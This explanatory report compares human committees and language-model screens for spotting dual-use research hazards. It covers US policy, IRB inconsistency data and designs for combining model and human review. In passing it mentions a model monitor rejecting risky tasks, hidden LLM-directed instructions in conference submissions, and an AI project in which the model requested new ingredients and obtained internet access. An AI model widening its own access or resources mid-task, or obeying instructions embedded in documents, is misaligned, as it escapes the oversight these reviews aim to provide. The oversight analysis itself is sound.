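The lead researcher screens her own project first. Before she applies for federal money, she must decide whether it meets either definition and confirm her answer in writing. Weakening a vaccine's protection is one of the seven outcomes, so she declares the project potentially dangerous. She then writes a first analysis of the risks and benefits with her university's *institutional review entity*, a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. A designated official certifies that the application is accurate.

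The funding agency checks her answer and, if it wants to fund the project, asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Besides adding better locks and restricting computer access, the plan must change the experiment so that the dangerous outcome won't happen. For example, the team might test harmless fragments of the virus instead of whole viruses, though that would answer only part of the original question.

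The plan then goes to a single independent body that serves the whole government. Its members' fields include molecular biology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies can also share what they know. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited review. The agency makes the final decision. If the project goes ahead, the university's panel checks it at least once a year.

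Other committees review different aspects of the same project. The biosafety committee asks whether the laboratory can contain the virus, and the animal care committee considers the animals' welfare. If the team also wants blood samples from farm workers, an IRB looks at consent, privacy and the risk of taking the blood, but not at what someone could do with a list of changes that defeat a vaccine.

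If the researcher had mistakenly answered "no" at the start, her university would still have had to confirm that it had evaluated the proposal. The funding agency is also supposed to catch projects that applicants have wrongly cleared. If both missed the problem, the remaining safeguard would be an audit. The independent body may check up to 25% of each year's negative answers at random, so the wrong "no" would have at most a one-in-four chance of reaching an auditor, who might also miss the problem.

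The penalties are meant to discourage a careless "no". A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose her funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. But a "yes" leads to two rounds of analysis, a wait of about three months and perhaps a weaker experiment. It's hard to say which will matter more to a researcher who isn't sure.

### What the rules leave out

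Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. The policy applies when a team proposes to make an agent that a computer model designed. It permits purely computational work, even work meant to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A group of federal agencies will monitor developments.

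It is hard to decide whether rules on dual-use research should cover AI models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that models trained on biological data can increasingly predict which species a virus will infect and what a mutation will do, questions that used to require animal experiments. The vaccine team might get some of its answer from such a model, and that part of the project would produce no virus to contain. But a prediction is less useful to an attacker than a tested result, and a rule against the models would restrict a lot of harmless science. *Virologist Opinions*, which is based on interviews with virologists about AI, warns that badly designed restrictions could lose many of the benefits without reducing the biological risk much. It also notes that the 2024 policy said little about computational work.

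In *Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI*, published in Nature, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) account for the risks of AI and other recent technologies. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they also want these policies to acknowledge the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses. This is more a direction for reform than a rule a committee could apply. Someone would still have to decide when a series of predictions becomes as worrying as an experiment, which is probably harder than revising a definition.

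Screening requirements also depend on funding. A research institution that takes federal funds must look for dangerous work in all its life-science research, including projects funded by others, while an institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists privately funded research and the convergence of AI with the life sciences among the issues for Congress to consider. Like the DURC policy before it, the July policy does not cover AI research such as the jailbreak collection.

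The Netherlands has a much lighter tool for the first step, which Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dual-Use Quickscan*. On a website from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, a researcher who works with microorganisms answers 15 yes-or-no questions about the organism, the knowledge and technology involved, and the consequences of misuse. The answers indicate the project's dual-use potential, and the researcher can take the result to the institution's biosafety adviser. Daniel Greene, an American biosecurity researcher, calls the Quickscan a well-done example of a scanning tool.

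The Quickscan and the American declaration both rely on the researcher's own judgement. Researchers using the Dutch Quickscan answer a series of small questions with no penalty attached, so they have little reason to distort their answers even slightly. The American declaration requires one formal answer, with the researcher's career at stake. The Dutch approach may well reveal more honest doubts, while the American one gives somebody the power to stop the project. A country could use both in sequence.

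### How reviewers handle AI research

AI research has no equivalent of the biosafety committee. Its best-established ethics checks come at conferences, where the field publishes much of its work. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and ethics reviewers then read it and advise the organisers. The conference can ask for changes or refuse the paper. By then the team has finished the experiments and may already have posted the paper online, so this review mostly affects how the team describes a risk it has already created.

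Stanford University moved the check earlier, so that applicants to a large AI grant programme receive no money until it is complete. Its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review*, covers the risks to society that an IRB must leave out. Applicants write a statement of those risks and how they will address them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and can go back and forth with the applicants to improve it.

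After the first year, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the researchers. All were willing to submit future projects for review, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The panel's most common concerns included dual use, harm to minority groups, the lack of diverse stakeholders in the research plan, and who was represented in the data. The sample was small, so the 58% has a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 77%. The figure is also self-reported, and people whose grants depend on a panel may be inclined to speak well of it. The survey can't show whether the panel found the most serious risks or whether the changes prevented any harm. Still, if even 37% of the researchers changed a design because of a few pages of questions, the review achieved a good deal for little effort.

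AI companies mostly publish accounts of how they assess models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's safety evaluations of Co-Scientist are both useful, but neither is a review of each research idea at the company before work starts. A company could have an excellent committee for that purpose, or none, and outsiders couldn't tell which. To show them, it would have to publish how many projects its reviewers read, changed and stopped each year.

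### How often reviewers agree

The cleanest way to measure committees' consistency is to give many of them the same proposal. American medical researchers used to do this unintentionally, because a study at several hospitals needed approval from each hospital's IRB. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) follows one low-risk study through 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

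| Decision on the same study | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

If you picked two of these sites at random, they would have made the same decision only about 56% of the time. The researchers spent roughly 4,680 hours of staff time on the approvals over 19 months. The choice between expedited and full review isn't a final verdict, so the boards probably differed less about whether the study should go ahead than the table suggests. But the choice does depend on how risky a board thinks a study is, and here the boards had the same study and the same federal regulations in front of them. (Most American studies at several sites now need only one IRB. This saves a great deal of time, but it also means that nobody finds out what the other boards would have decided.)

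Experts on dual-use research have to judge rare and unusual cases, whereas IRBs see a steady supply of similar ones. These experts can disagree widely about the same paper. By late 2011, two teams had made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave important details out of the teams' papers. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of both. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing one, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other with further changes.

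A split of 12 to 6 means that two members picked at random would have disagreed 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had voted by coin toss. The members were among the best-informed people in the country, and they had the full manuscripts and months to consider them. The case reached the board because it was hard, so the figure doesn't show how often experts disagree about ordinary proposals. But for the most difficult cases, which a screen is meant to find, a single expert's verdict is not a reliable way to establish the right answer. The same members also came to a different conclusion at the second meeting, after the manuscripts had been revised and the board had received new information.

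Disagreement may also come from the rules. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the US government, argued that overlapping terms and scope in the policies of the time could lead researchers and oversight groups to interpret them inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* also describes a mix of policies. Some impose requirements, others only give guidance, and some apply only to listed agents or federally funded work. MITRE's argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement. A single policy should reduce confusion over scope, but it can't do much when two experts expect different results from the same research.

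The best measurement of reviewers' consistency in AI research concerns their judgments of quality. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report an experiment at NeurIPS in which two separate committees reviewed the same 10% of submissions. The committees disagreed about 23% of those papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. Ethics reviewers may be more or less consistent, but they work in the same crowded system under the same deadlines.

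A careful committee can also miss a hazard because nobody sends it the proposal. From 2017, a panel at the US health department was supposed to review research on enhanced pathogens before it was funded. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, and that NIH-supported coronavirus experiments in Wuhan never reached the panel although they should have. NIH held that such work fell outside the policy (see EcoHealth Alliance in the mousepox section). Whoever is right, the decision that mattered was whether to refer the experiments, and the panel's experts had no part in it. The panel also reviewed too few cases for anyone to estimate its error rate.

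Journals are the last to screen research, and they do so largely voluntarily. The July policy suggests only that publishers "should consider" setting up procedures for potentially dangerous work. The American Society for Microbiology has screened manuscripts for dual-use concerns for years, and Greene cites it as an example of how a publisher can handle large numbers of papers. He adds that the preprint server bioRxiv has not shared information about its practices. Even a complete count of flagged manuscripts would be hard to interpret. A journal that flags two papers in 10,000 might have careless editors, or it might receive very few dangerous papers, perhaps because earlier reviewers stopped them or because authors send such work elsewhere. Someone would have to reread a sample of the papers that passed to find out which explanation is right.

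Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the approved minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings online. Researchers could use these minutes for a proper study of the committees, comparing what different universities' committees asked for on similar projects. The minutes are an imperfect record, because committees may write less when they know the public will read them.

### What people do besides reading

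These figures all measure how consistently people judge a case, but a committee can also question the researcher. It might ask why she needs the whole virus, or what she would do if the effect turned out stronger than she expected. Her answer may settle the matter, and the way she answers is sometimes informative too. A vague reply from someone who has worked on a virus for ten years is a bad sign, and a reviewer who only reads the proposal would miss it. The Stanford panel questions applicants in this way, though in writing.

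Local reviewers also know things that aren't in the proposal. A biosafety officer may remember that the freezer alarm failed last winter, or that the only person trained for this work has just left. Committees receive some of this knowledge through accident reports. Current rules require significant accidents and illnesses to be reported to NIH within 30 days, and certain exposures immediately. At the national level, intelligence agencies may know something about a foreign collaborator that the applicant doesn't. The drawback of local reviewers is their loyalty to colleagues and the university, since they may have lunch with the researcher and share her interest in the university's grant income. The July policy bars conflicts of interest with the research under review, but it would be difficult to exclude every reviewer who is friends with the researcher.

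People with authority can require a different experiment and then check that the team does it. In the vaccine example, the university's panel would compare the work with the approved plan each year. If the team found it might have made something that meets the definition of dangerous research, it would have to stop at once and, within 24 hours, tell the panel, the university's designated official and the funder.

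This arrangement depends on the team noticing and reporting the problem, and on the work moving slowly enough for a yearly check to be useful. Under the July policy, a researcher must also update the funder if the project's aims, key people or institutions change. In GPT-5's protein-synthesis project, neither the model's request for new ingredients nor its new internet access would have required such an update. The project took six months, so a yearly review could have come after it ended.

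## How do model and human review compare, and how can they be combined?

Apparently nobody has published a study in which a model and human experts judged the same AI-written proposals for dual-use risk. *SafeScientist* comes closest, with a small check of GPT-4o's safety scores against human ratings. Better comparisons exist for ethics review, although that review mostly concerns harm to participants.

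### Studies in which both judged the same documents

The largest comparison is in *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models 100 real, anonymised ethics applications in which experts had marked the broken rules. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) studied a single proposal closely.

Two studies of clinical research fall in between. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2024) asked four models about seven case studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* had three models check the participant information sheets from six clinical trials against the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority.

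In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the more basic skill of whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the ethically relevant facts from Japanese research documents. Only *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* used AI-written proposals, and its human and model scorers rated them for accuracy and completeness rather than hazard.

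| Study | Cases | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 100 ethics applications | Broken rules marked by experts | GPT-4.1 alone found 15% of them, and the full Mirror system found 94% |
| Hey and colleagues | 1 social media proposal | Reports by two ethicists | All ten model reports included the 3 issues that both ethicists raised |
| Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan | 7 case studies | Validated cases | Weak on some risks to participants and on the use of placebos |
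| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* | 6 trial applications | Two blinded assessors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, with 77.6% of its answers rated "very good" |
| Fukataki and colleagues | Protocols and consent forms | Correct extraction of facts | Agreement of 80% to 100% |
| *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* | Trial proposals by several models | Human scorers | People and models chose the same proposals as most and least complete |

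Ding and colleagues give the clearest count of misses and false alarms. For every 100 broken rules, GPT-4.1 found 15 and reported about 54 problems that weren't real. A committee that relied on it would have missed most of the faults and spent most of its time on false alarms. The share of faulty applications caught may be higher than 15%, because these rates count individual rules. An application with five broken rules would go back to its author even if the model found only one.

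The full system did much better because it checked each application against specific rules instead of asking one model for a general opinion. It turned laws and guidelines into separate rules, each stating when it applies, who must follow it and what they must do. For each application, it selected every rule that might apply, looked up the five most relevant passages for each rule, and asked the model whether the application complied. With this help, GPT-4.1 found 63% of the violations. A much smaller model, which the team had trained on about 41,000 questions and answers about research ethics, found 94%, with about 29 false reports for every 100 real violations.

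A dual-use screen could copy this method for some of its questions, such as whether a plan says who will have access to a dataset. That is easy to check against the text. It is harder to judge whether an experiment will probably make a virus more transmissible, because the proposal may not contain the answer. Even the 94% may not hold for unusual proposals, since the 100 applications were mostly standard life-science studies.

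Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found that their models missed some risks to participants, and some ways to reduce those risks, when given a single prompt. Using several prompts produced better answers, so asking about each kind of harm separately may catch more risks than asking about all of them at once.

Hey and colleagues' single case shows what people and models each focused on when reviewing the same proposal. A research team planned to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about beauty products for young girls and study how the videos' language had changed. Their university's IRB had approved the project as exempt. Two ethicists each wrote a report on the proposal, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote five from nearly the same instructions.

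The ethicists agreed with each other on only 3 of the 12 issues they raised, which were biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of children. (The paper's text gives the total as 11, but its table lists 12.) All ten model reports included those three. Together, the reports covered 10 of the 12, but that overstates what one report would catch, because some issues appeared in only one or two of them. The instructions also gave everyone a strong hint by naming privacy and vulnerable populations as common categories.

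The models missed two issues, neither of which was on the list in the instructions. One ethicist raised the energy that AI tools consume, and the other asked whether the study technically involved human participants. Every model report discussed whether the team could justify not obtaining consent, but none addressed whether the rules on consent applied.

Neither ethicist discussed how to share the findings without inviting misuse or misinterpretation, which was the closest any of the issues came to dual use. Between five and seven of the ten model reports did, as the paper's table and text give different counts.

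### Speed, questions and local knowledge

Models and people also differ in speed. The models in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* took between 7 and 23 minutes per application. The University of North Carolina's *Review Process Overview* gives a median of 58 days for a full committee review in 2025. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* gives 22 days for the third quarter of 2026, based on nine reviews.

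Most of those days are spent waiting rather than reading. The median times at UNC are 29 days with the committee and 29 with the researcher, so even an instant model review would leave about half the delay.

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Open hazards | Measured: SafeScientist's monitor rejected 87% of undisguised risky tasks | Argued: a specialist should recognise most of them |
| Unforeseen hazards | Argued: wide reading may help, but a fair test needs results published after training | Argued: the approval of the mousepox experiment is one disputed case |
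| Consistency | Measured: alpha of 0.33 to just under 0.80 when GPT-4.1 scored papers three times | Measured: two of 43 IRB sites picked at random made the same decision 56% of the time |
| Speed | Measured: 7 to 23 minutes for a set of checks | Measured: medians of 22 and 58 days for full review |
| Cost | Measured: 16 cents to grade 48 biology answers | Measured: $240 for one person to grade the same answers |
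| Local knowledge | Argued: limited to the documents it receives | Argued: knows the laboratory, and may be too loyal to it |
| Ability to ask questions | Argued: can write good questions, but somebody has to answer them | Measured by survey: 58% of researchers said Stanford's panel influenced their design |
| Accountability | Argued: nobody can discipline a model, so its owner or user must answer for it | Argued: a named official signs the decision and can face consequences |

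The most important missing figure is how often human dual-use committees miss openly stated hazards. Without it, nobody can tell whether SafeScientist's 87% is better or worse than human review.

*Mirror* includes an attempt to have models ask questions as a committee would, with several agents playing the members and another playing the lead researcher. One of the ten invented test cases was a family study of a hereditary disease. An agent playing a genetics expert asked what would happen if testing showed that a child wasn't related to a stated parent. The simulated researcher had no clear plan, so the system recorded an unresolved issue that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had both missed.

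Simulating the researcher seems a good way to find gaps in a document. But the simulation has no information about the laboratory beyond what the document contains. The real researcher might have had a sensible plan that she forgot to write down, so someone would still have to ask her.

Local knowledge can be as ordinary as knowing how an institution's protocols are usually formatted. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes an IRB whose members noticed protocols that didn't follow their institution's usual format and concluded that AI had written them. They may have been wrong about some, but a model that read only one of these protocols wouldn't have known that its format was unusual. Giving the model a few earlier protocols from the same institution would partly fix this.

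### Three ways to combine them

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are hazardous. Suppose also that the model catches 70% of the hazardous proposals and flags 10% of the harmless ones, while a human reader catches 80% of the hazardous proposals and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. I invented all four rates.

The laboratory could have the model screen the proposals first, so that the committee reads only those it flags and makes the final decision. Alternatively, the model and the committee could each read every proposal independently, and either could stop one. Or the model could read the proposals that the committee passed and point out what the committee may have overlooked. The committee would then reread those proposals and decide again.

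| Arrangement | Human readings | Hazards missed | Hazards missed if errors have a correlation of 0.3 | Harmless proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Model sorts, people read flags | 106 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Both read everything | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 144 |
| Model reads after the committee | 1,095 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 54 |

When people read only the proposals the model flags, they see 7 hazardous and 99 harmless ones. They recognise 80% of the 7 hazards, or 5.6, so 4.4 of the 10 hazards get through. That is more than when people read everything, because the model has to flag each hazard and a reader then has to recognise it. Stopping every proposal the model flags would miss only 3 hazards, but it would also stop 99 harmless proposals.

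Sorting makes sense when people can't read everything. If the laboratory could read only 106 proposals and chose them at random, it would catch fewer than one hazard on average. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports that supporters of AI in ethics review make a similar argument, saying models could find errors and omissions and free people for harder questions. Ethics offices can have a large workload, and UNC's received 26,180 submissions of all kinds in 2025.

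Using a model to sort submissions doesn't always reduce human reviewers' work enough. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had 56 ethics reviewers and 24,661 submissions. If a model had flagged 10% of the submissions, each ethics reviewer would have had about 44 papers to review.

If the model and the committee both read every proposal, they miss the fewest hazards but also stop 144 harmless proposals. Most laboratories would find that intolerable and would have someone recheck the flagged proposals. Having the model read after the committee does roughly this. It requires 95 extra readings and, if the errors are independent, cuts misses by more than half compared with the committee alone. This calculation assumes that the committee rereads proposals with an open mind. If the committee recovered only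 half of the hazards the model pointed out, because people dislike admitting they overlooked something, the combined review would miss 1.3 hazards instead of 0.9.

When the model and human reviewers tend to miss the same hazards, both arrangements in which people read every proposal become weaker, because the model catches fewer of the hazards that people miss. The sorting arrangement improves slightly, because people recognise more of the hazards that the model passes on to them.

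The choice matters most when hazards are subtle. If the model caught only 20% of them, roughly the rate in the tests with hazards in attached files, sorting would miss 8.4 of the 10. Having the model and the committee read everything in parallel would miss 1.6, and having the model read after the committee would miss 1.7. A laboratory therefore needs good evidence of its model's recall on subtle hazards if it relies on sorting, but can use a weaker model if people read everything.

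### RAND's planned observatory

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a website that will track AI tools for biology, such as protein-design programs, and assess how people could misuse them. Automated web searches will eventually look for new tools. A specialised language model will then read the tools' technical descriptions and help decide which ones experts should examine first.

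The plan builds on an earlier index that RAND made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They assessed 57 advanced tools and rated 13 Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. Nearly half of the tools were therefore rated Red or Amber, a far higher share than one would expect among research proposals.

This makes the sorting much easier. A model that caught 70% of the tools of concern and flagged 10% of the rest would flag about 20 tools correctly and 3 incorrectly, so 87% of its flags would be right. At the same rates, only about 7% of its flags on the 1,000 proposals would be right. The 87% figure may fall as the searches bring in ordinary tools as well as the most advanced ones.

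RAND could test the language model on the 57 tools before relying on it. Even if the model flagged all 13 Red tools, its miss rate could still be as high as 21%. The model will also depend on what developers write about their tools, and developers who want users have little reason to describe possible misuse.

The observatory will include a calculator that estimates a tool's risk and suggests safeguards, based on what developers enter about its features and their release plans. RAND says the calculator won't work as a safety certificate. Like the Dutch Quickscan, it relies on honest answers from the people whose work it assesses. The public will see summaries, and only trusted government users will see the more detailed assessments.

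### Do people defer to a model's verdict?

A human check adds less if the person just accepts the model's answer. *Chat-IRB?*, a discussion of language models for ethics committees, warns that reviewers may come to see a fluent model as an expert and accept its suggestions without question. It also considers whether some deference might be reasonable if the model is accurate and the committee knows little about ethics. That question is fair for ethics review but harder to apply to dual-use screening while the model's accuracy on real proposals is unknown.

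Even partial deference to the model could let many more hazardous proposals through. Suppose the model and a human reviewer both read every proposal, but the reviewer sees the model's verdict first. The reviewer is less careful with proposals the model has passed, and catches only 40% of the hazardous ones among them instead of 80%. The model passes 3 of the 10 hazardous proposals, so the two together miss an average of 1.8 instead of 0.6.

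The ICML 2026 experiment offers only indirect evidence on this question, because it tested reviewers' use of language models rather than comparing model reviews with human ones. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some of the conference's reviewers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the looser policy were slightly longer.

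But neither policy let reviewers ask a model what it thought of a paper, so reviewers who followed the rules had no model verdict to defer to. In a survey afterwards, 36.5% of reviewers under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use, and 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Some of them probably saw a model's opinion, but the experiment compared the two policies and didn't measure how reviewers responded to a particular verdict. The averages could also have stayed similar despite some deference, if models' opinions raised some papers' scores and lowered others.

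An experiment at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, tested how reviewers respond to criticism from a model. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a system that read reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. It sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, averaging three or four comments per review. The reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments and that they could ignore them. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews.

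Most reviewers (73%) didn't do what the model suggested. This is mildly reassuring, but some of them may never have read the comments. Improving a review is also a much smaller step than reversing a decision on somebody's research.

A direct test of how much reviewers defer to a model would be fairly simple. Reviewers would judge a set of proposals with known hazards, and a random half of the reviewers would first see a model's verdicts, some of them deliberately wrong. If reviewers missed 20% of the hazards on their own and 45% after seeing a mistaken "pass", the difference of 25 percentage points would measure their deference.

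Until someone does this, the safest design is to hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. The software should enforce this, since more than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers who were completely banned from using language models used them anyway. A reviewer could still paste the proposal into another chatbot. The ICML organisers hid instructions for language models in submissions, which helped them identify several hundred reviews that had broken the rules.

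### Checks on a working screen

A laboratory can test its screen during normal use by adding proposals with known hazards to the queue. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only 1 of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed such a high miss rate, because a review that misses a flaw looks much like a review of a paper without one.

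A laboratory can test the model and the human reader by planting hazardous proposals among the real ones. The planted proposals have to look like all the others, and the laboratory should record whether the model, the reader, both or neither caught each one. It can then calculate how often each misses a hazard and how often both miss the same one. Catching every hazard in a small set can't rule out a substantial miss rate. The planted text should name a hazard only in general terms, so that the test doesn't create a dangerous document, and somebody must remove each planted proposal before it gets funded.

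People should also read a random sample of the proposals that the screen passes, to measure how well the screen works. When the model sorts the 1,000 proposals, 894 pass without a human reading them, and 3 of those are hazardous. Reading a tenth of the 894 takes 89 more readings and has a 22% chance of catching at least one hazardous proposal, so the sample offers little protection.

The measurement also takes a long time. After ten such batches, readers who never miss a hazard might find none in the 894 proposals sampled. That result would still be compatible with 30 hazards among the 8,940 that passed, the number in the example. The laboratory could find hazards faster by also reading proposals that scored just below the threshold. It should count those separately, because they would distort the estimate from the random sample.

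Researchers need a way to appeal a flag. They should receive the reason for it in writing, and someone who wasn't involved in the first decision should reply to the appeal by a fixed date. A researcher might argue that a rule doesn't apply to the project, much as one of the ethicists did in Hey and colleagues' study. If appeals keep overturning flags on the same criterion, the laboratory should rewrite that criterion.

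The number of successful appeals will understate the number of false alarms because some researchers won't appeal a mistaken flag. A student, for example, may change topics where a senior professor would appeal. The laboratory can check for this by having a second expert read a sample of flagged proposals whose authors didn't appeal. Nobody seems to have tested an appeal process for this kind of screen, so the case for one rests on reasoning rather than test results.

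Some hazards appear only in the results, so the laboratory needs a second review when they arrive. When reviewers approve a proposal, they could list the results that would change their minds, such as a much stronger effect than the team intended. A model could compare the data with this list after every round of experiments and pause the work if anything matched. It should also look for dangers that aren't on the list. A person would then decide whether the project could continue.

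If the reviewers, both people and models, also record forecasts of each project's results, the laboratory can later compare these with what happened to measure how well the reviewers forecast. A useful record would take many projects, because most research produces no dangerous surprises.
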